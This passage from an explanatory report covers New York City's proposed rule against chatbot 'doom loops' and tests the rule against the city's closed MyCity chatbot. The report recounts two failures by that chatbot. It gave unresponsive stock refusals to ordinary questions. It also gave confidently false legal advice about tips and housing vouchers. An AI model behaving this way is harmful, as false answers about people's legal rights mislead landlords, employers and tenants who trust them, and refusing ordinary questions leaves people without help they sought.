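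The rule would prohibit a company that promises customer service from repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to menus that don't address their problem, or giving them unresponsive, irrelevant or wrong information. It would treat this as both deceptive and unconscionable, a legal term for practices that take gross advantage of a customer.

Companies would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including how many conversations the system resolved without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had used it in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa points out that companies often treat the first figure as a measure of success, although it counts customers who give up in frustration along with those who get help. Some of those failures show up in the second figure, because people with an unsolved problem often come back.

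A first violation would cost $525, a second $1,050, and each later one $3,500. A single fine for a faulty system would be trivial for a large company, but if the city counted every customer the system failed as a separate violation, the fines could soon reach millions of dollars. The department can also sue companies that violate the city's Consumer Protection Law, on which the rule is based, and ask a court to order them to change their practices and repay customers, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

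The department can already act against some bad chatbots without the new rule. It has sued CarGurus, a car-shopping site, accusing it of using a misleading AI chatbot, junk fees and false advertising, according to Newsroom America's repost of the city notice. But the department can currently challenge a practice as unconscionable only after a lengthy rulemaking, according to WilmerHale. A bill introduced on 12 November, which Mamdani and Levine support, would remove that step.

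### Whether the closed chatbot would have complied

The rule proposed by Mamdani's administration would apply to a bank's chatbot, but probably not to one run by the city. The Consumer Protection Law covers practices in the "sale, lease, rental, or loan" of consumer goods or services, and the city's chatbot was free for business owners to use. Levine also described the rule as one for companies.

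The MyCity chatbot would likely have met the disclosure requirement. The city advertised it as an AI tool from the first day, and by January 2026 visitors had to accept its limitations before typing a question.

The chatbot's record on access to a person is weaker. Adams had said at the launch that the city would connect people to a human when the bot could not help, but OTI classed the chatbot as "fully autonomous", which suggests that the city never added this handover. Basic compliance would have been simple. New York already employs people to answer questions at 311, so the chatbot could have offered a button that put the user in line for an operator. Making sure the operator knew the rules on tips and vouchers would have been harder.

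The chatbot's refusals are close to what the rule describes. Its stock reply to the auditors' question about restaurant trash was unresponsive in the ordinary sense, and OTI's own records listed many similar failures. A company with such results would have to explain them, although the department would still have to show that the company had failed customers repeatedly and unreasonably.

It is harder to tell whether the illegal advice broke the rule, even though it was much more harmful. The chatbot's statement that employers may take a cut of tips was erroneous. But if "repeatedly" means several bad replies to the same customer, a single confident wrong answer might not break the rule, because an owner who believed it had no reason to ask again. If the word means the same bad reply to many customers, the wrong answer about housing vouchers that ten Markup staff members each got would be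 good evidence of a violation.

The yearly figures would miss this kind of error under either reading. A landlord who believed the chatbot's false answer that he could turn away a tenant with a voucher would leave satisfied and not come back within 72 hours. The system would count his conversation as resolved without a transfer, just as it would if the answer had been correct. The proposal is aimed at customers who know that a machine has failed them, but the people most at risk from the MyCity chatbot did not know its answers were wrong.

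A company could meet the rest of the rule by disclosing that its chatbot is AI and offering a button for reaching a person, and still tell people something false about their legal rights, as the city did in 2024. Most people would never press the button because they would think they had their answer. To prevent false answers, the company would have to test the chatbot's answers before customers relied on them.

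### Objections and current status

Companies are likely to object to such a rule mainly because of the cost of staff. *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) quotes Klestoff, a lawyer at ZwillGen, who expects companies will still want to automate but will need more workforce planning and will probably save less money. The administration would be unlikely to see the smaller savings as a flaw, because part of the savings comes from customers who give up.

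The US Chamber of Commerce has objected to a separate set of ten AI bills before the City Council. In its testimony, published in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the business group complained that broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could cover routine customer service tools. That objection doesn't apply to the department's proposed rule, which is meant to cover those tools. The Chamber also wants clear, objective standards in place before enforcement begins, and this complaint is relevant to the rule because a company reading it cannot easily tell how many irrelevant replies would be unreasonable.

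The rule might also burden a small shop more than a national chain, since the shop would have to keep and compile the yearly figures without a compliance department. Offering a route to help should be much easier for the shop. Brinsa describes a comment on the proposal from an anonymous New Yorker who had spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's automated phone system just to leave a message. The commenter asked only for a voicemail inbox, not for a person to pick up, and the draft rule lists leaving a message among its alternatives.

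The administration has called its proposed rule the first of its kind in the country, and *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) said the city could be the first place to protect consumers in this way. California will probably do so sooner. From 1 January 2027, its businesses must try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026). New York's proposal goes beyond a time limit by addressing what chatbots tell people.

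In early December 2026, the rule was still a proposal. The department had scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and was accepting written comments until 18 December. Levine said the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would then get a transition period to change their systems.
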